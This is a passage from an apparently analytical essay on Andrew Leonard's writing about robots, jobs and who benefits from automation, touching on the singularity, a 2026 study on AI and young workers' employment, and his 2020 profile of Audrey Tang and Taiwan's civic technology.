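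The complaint is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the policies would fail. A company can want something for selfish reasons and still be right about its effects, and Acemoglu had told Leonard the year before that far more spending on education and training would be necessary. The better objection is that education helps people compete for skilled jobs but doesn't change the share of income that goes to the machines' owners. Leonard did not say in this article what he would do instead. In 2013 he had reported, without endorsing it, Ford's proposal for a guaranteed minimum income with extra rewards for education. He gave Schmidt some credit, because nobody had been discussing the downside when he attended the festival a year earlier.

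The second article, *A surprising new warning on robots and jobs*, followed at the end of the month. The Economist had warned in a special report that robots might destroy more jobs than they created. Leonard joked that when a magazine so devoted to free markets begins to worry, it is time to grab survival gear and head for the back country. He found the warning so hedged that its thesis was hard to see, but he was interested in a change of opinion among economists. The report quoted Nick Bloom of Stanford, who said his colleagues used to assume new wealth would create new jobs elsewhere, but many now took the short- and medium-term risk seriously.

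The Economist also hoped that the fruits of higher productivity "will be distributed so as to allow" people to work less. "Wouldn't that be nice!" Leonard wrote. "The real question is: distributed by whom?" He thought the benefits of a robot utopia were unlikely to spread widely without strong political leadership, and he saw very little evidence that any government knew what to do.

His reasoning takes up only a few sentences, but it is easy to fill in. Robots may be able to produce enough for everyone, but what they produce belongs first to their owners. In the past most people got their share of production through wages, which people replaced by robots no longer earn. Taxes and public spending are the obvious substitute. Competition could also push prices down, as Worstall expected, or ordinary people could own the robots through shares and pension funds. But lower prices and share ownership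 do least for people who have neither a wage nor savings, so Leonard had good grounds for saying that the output was unlikely to be widely shared without political action.

Neither article mentions the singularity, and Leonard's argument does not depend on it, because software can replace a bookkeeper without being more intelligent than one. Vinge had expected technological unemployment as a milder effect on the way to superhuman machines, so a reader of his 1993 essay might see Leonard's subject as an early sign of the singularity, though Leonard does not make that connection. His question of who benefits would still apply if Kurzweil turned out to be right about 2045, since a cure for ageing also has to reach people who cannot pay for it.

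Leonard's article on the Economist mentioned the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who with Andrew McAfee had predicted trouble for moderately skilled workers. Twelve years later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. So far this loss is narrower than the one Leonard feared, and it has fallen on people starting out. Leonard's question was who gets the gains, which employment figures don't measure.

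### Collective intelligence, twenty years later

In the 1999 profile, Leonard speculated that the Net was becoming an embryonic superintelligence, and credited Vinge with the milder hope that open-source software was making people collectively smarter. He returned to that milder hope in May 2020, when he interviewed Audrey Tang, a programmer who was then Taiwan's digital minister. In the transcript, Tang and Leonard (2020), he recalls "really buying in" to the power of collective intelligence during the 1990s. He thought a global network "would increase our intelligence", help people solve problems and strengthen democracy. Instead, he says, Americans used it to seek their own truths in bubbles, and it "weaponized the culture wars". Even in the 1990s he had some doubts. When Wired editors asked him in about 1996 whether the Internet would defeat the Chinese Communist Party, he remembered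 Tiananmen and doubted it.

Leonard's profile of Tang appeared in Wired that July, and PDIS, Tang's office in the Taiwanese government, posted the text. Leonard writes of the late 1990s, "The geek rapture was at hand." He is referring to the belief that open-source programming would be a model for a better society, not to the singularity, which people often mock as a rapture for nerds. He describes disappointment with people on networks, which does not bear on whether a machine could become superhuman.

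He thought Taiwan might be an exception. When masks ran short in February 2020, an engineer named Howard Wu built an online map where anyone could report which shops had them in stock. It became so popular that Google's charges reached $26,000 by the second day. Tang persuaded the premier to distribute masks through pharmacies and publish their stock, and volunteers used the data to build many free applications. Tang also promoted Pol.is, a program in which people can agree or disagree with a statement but cannot reply to it. Without a reply button, Tang said, trolls lose interest, and the software can look for statements that people on different sides accept.

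This is a more modest kind of collective intelligence than the one Leonard imagined in 1999, and he could describe how it worked. It also depended on conditions in Taiwan. Kharis Templeman, a political scientist at Stanford, told him that Tang was almost "a trailing indicator", appointed because the government was already fairly open to civic groups. Leonard doubted the methods would work in the United States, where even wearing a mask had become a sign of party loyalty. He told Tang that trust between citizens and government was broken there and asked how to fix it. Tang advised him to start small, with communities whose members could still understand one another's experience.
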